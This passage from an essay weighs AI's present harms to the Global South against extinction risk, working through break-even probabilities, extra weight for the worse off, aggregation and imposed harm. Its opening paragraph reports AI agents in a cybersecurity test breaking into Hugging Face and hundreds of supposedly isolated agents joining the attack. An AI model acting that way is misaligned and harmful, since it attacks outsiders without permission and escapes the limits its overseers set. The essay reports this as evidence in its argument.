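Events in 2026 also make it harder to list misalignment of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement under "none observed", as El Louadi's paper does. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In September, Anthropic said that its Claude models now "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people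 still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate. The attack killed nobody, and Anthropic has not had an intelligence explosion, but systems that attack outsiders without permission or help to build their successors are at least early versions of what El Louadi was looking for.

The observable harms are also less certain than the contrast suggests. El Louadi's main figure for job losses, more than 300 million jobs "at risk" from AI, is a forecast, as are the deaths from AI's emissions. The deaths in Gaza are certain, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to them.

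The break-even probability already accounts for certainty, since a death that has happened counts as one death and a 1% chance of a death counts as a hundredth of one. Giving present harms extra weight because they are certain would count that certainty twice.

A better version of the argument is that we can't do sensible arithmetic with very small, made-up probabilities. Anyone can claim that their project has a 1-in-100-billion chance of saving the world, and nobody could prove them wrong. If future lives are worth as much as Bostrom thinks, we would have to fund it. This is a good reason to be suspicious of break-even probabilities like 10⁻¹¹, which nobody can tell apart from zero, but not to ignore a 1% or 3% risk. We often act on less certain evidence, for example when we insure a house that will probably never burn down.

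### Extra weight for the worse off

Even if present harms are smaller than a risk of extinction, they could matter as much morally. One way to argue for this is to appeal to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose you could give an extra year of good health either to someone who has been ill since childhood or to someone who has always been well. A prioritarian would give it to the first person, even if both would enjoy it equally.

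A hundred dollars does more for a street seller in Manila than for a banker in London because the seller can buy medicine with it. Any measure of welfare will take that into account. On top of this difference in benefit, prioritarians give extra weight to the welfare of people who are worse off.

Giving priority to the worst off makes their deaths count for more, but there is no agreed weight. If each of their deaths counts five times, then 100,000 deaths count as 500,000, and the break-even probability of extinction rises from 0.0012% to 0.006%. For 204,000 deaths to match even a 0.4% chance of extinction, each would have to count about 160 times as much as the death of an average person.

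The bigger problem is that most of the people whom extinction would kill live in the Global South. If their deaths count five times as well, then extinction also becomes worse. With 83% of humanity in developing economies, the average weight of a death in an extinction is:

(0.83 × 5) + (0.17 × 1) = 4.3

The break-even probability for 100,000 deaths is then 500,000 ÷ (8.3 billion × 4.3), or 0.0014%, so the extra weight almost cancels out. Even someone who cared only about people in the South would get about the same answer, because a 1% chance of extinction means 69 million expected deaths there.

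Singh and Vale could reply that people in the South are not all equally badly off, and that AI harms some of the poorest and least protected among them. If the victims of present harms deserve a weight of 20 and everybody else's weight stays the same, the break-even probability is about 0.0056%. This helps their argument, but extinction would also kill the very worst off.

### Small chances for many people

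Another way to resist the arithmetic is to deny that we should always add up small harms to different people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a man trapped under equipment at a television station who is getting very painful electric shocks. To free him straight away, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Most of us think the station should interrupt the match, however many viewers there are. Each viewer loses only a few minutes of football, and none of them has a complaint as serious as his.

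Chances of death might work the same way. A 1% chance of extinction gives each of us a 1% chance of dying from it. Someone certain to die in a war would then have a complaint a hundred times as strong. If we compare people one at a time, we should save 100,000 people from certain death before we remove a 1% risk from everyone, even though removing the risk would save 830 times as many lives on average.

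This stops the small chances on the extinction side from adding up, without enlarging the present harm, so it is probably the strongest argument that defenders of the equivalence claim have.

But the strength of a complaint can depend on whether we judge it before or after we know what happens. Beforehand, everyone has a 1% chance of dying. Afterwards, either nobody has a complaint or 8.3 billion people have each lost their whole life, which is far worse than missing a few minutes of football. A mining company might have to choose between rescuing one trapped miner and buying equipment that removes a 1% chance of death for each of 1,000 others. If it always rescues the trapped miner, about ten others will die for each one it saves. All of the miners would have been safer, at the start of their careers, with a company that bought the equipment.

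The same reasoning also weakens the case against some of the harms that Singh and Vale describe. On the highest central estimate, AI's emissions in 2025 will kill 18,000 people, which gives the average person alive a 1-in-460,000 chance of being one of them. If small chances don't add up, nobody has much of a complaint about those emissions. In Gaza, where about one resident in thirty has died, each person's average risk of death in the war has been a little over 3%. That is close to the chance of extinction this century that the specialists in the tournament gave. A person in Gaza had at least as strong a complaint about the war as anyone has about a 3% risk of extinction, but not a hundred times as strong, unless we already knew who was going to die.

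### Harm that somebody imposes

People in the Global South did not agree to most of these harms, and many gain little from the technology. This matters morally. We mostly accept the risks that drivers impose on each other because nearly all of us benefit from roads. Driving would be much less fair if only the rich could drive and only the poor got run over. AI's carbon emissions are closer to this second case, since the United States produces most of them and people in hotter and poorer countries will suffer most of the harm. Civilians whom armies kill with the help of targeting software also do not benefit from it.

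Data labelling is less clear, because the workers may gain from the job even if the company exploits them.

The Delphi study has some evidence about who could put things right. On a five-point scale, experts usually rated AI users and members of the public at 4 or 5 for vulnerability. For responsibility, they rated the public at only 2 or 3, but gave 4 or 5 to the companies that build general-purpose AI and to the governments and regulators that oversee it. They didn't all agree about particular cases. One thought that a company that makes chatbots has no duty to protect call-centre workers, just as a company that makes solar panels has no duty to look after coal miners. On this view, the call centre that replaces its staff is responsible. That seems too generous to a chatbot company that advertises its product as a way to get rid of staff, though more than one party may be at fault.

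When somebody wrongfully imposes a harm, they have a duty to stop, and often to compensate the victims, whether the harm is large or small. Suppose a chemical plant is about to poison five people downstream, and on the same day a landslide traps 500 people in another valley. The plant's owner has to shut it down, and the fact that the landslide is worse doesn't excuse him. But a rescue service with only one helicopter should send it to the landslide. The wrong greatly affects what the owner must do, but it doesn't make five deaths as great a harm as 500.

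This is the best defense of Singh and Vale's claim about moral significance. An army that bombs families because a program put a name on a list must stop, even if the chance of extinction is 50%. Nobody should have to show that 3,700 wrongly listed people matter as much as 83 million before an AI company or a government owes them anything.

But it shows that the harm is as urgent as an existential risk only for the people causing it. A charity or foreign government that caused neither the harm nor the risk still has to decide where it can do the most good. That depends a great deal on the size of each problem, but also on how much can be done about it. El Louadi thinks job losses are highly tractable and a misaligned superintelligence is hardly tractable at all. If he is right, money spent on job losses could still save more people, though this wouldn't make the two problems equal in size.

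Companies impose a risk of extinction on other people, too. One Delphi expert pointed out that developers could make trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but would never have to pay for killing everyone. A farmer in Niger who has never used a chatbot gains even less from that risk than from a data centre in Texas. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to impose harm on people who gain little from it has a reason to object to both present-day harms and the risk of extinction.

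### Poverty and disease without AI

Any weight that makes AI's harms count for more would also apply to harms unrelated to AI. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. At that rate, it kills 204,000 people, the deliberately high total for AI, in about four months. The break-even probability for one year of malaria is 0.007%, or 0.036% with a weight of five. If extra weight for the worse off made AI's present harms "existential-level", then malaria, dirty water, tuberculosis and ordinary poverty would have qualified long before.

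People are responsible for AI's harms, whereas mosquitoes spread malaria. That gives AI companies and armies a reason to stop what they are doing but, as with the chemical plant, it doesn't make the harm larger than malaria's.

Singh and Vale might instead accept the comparison. They think the North has also imposed much of the South's poverty, through colonialism and the pursuit of capital, so they could say that all of it is existential-level harm and that AI is the latest part. That position would be consistent, and the numbers would be far larger. Nearly five million children under five die every year, most of them in poorer countries and many from causes that cheap medicine could prevent. But AI would then contribute only a small part of the harm, and the argument would be about global poverty rather than what AI is doing to the Global South.
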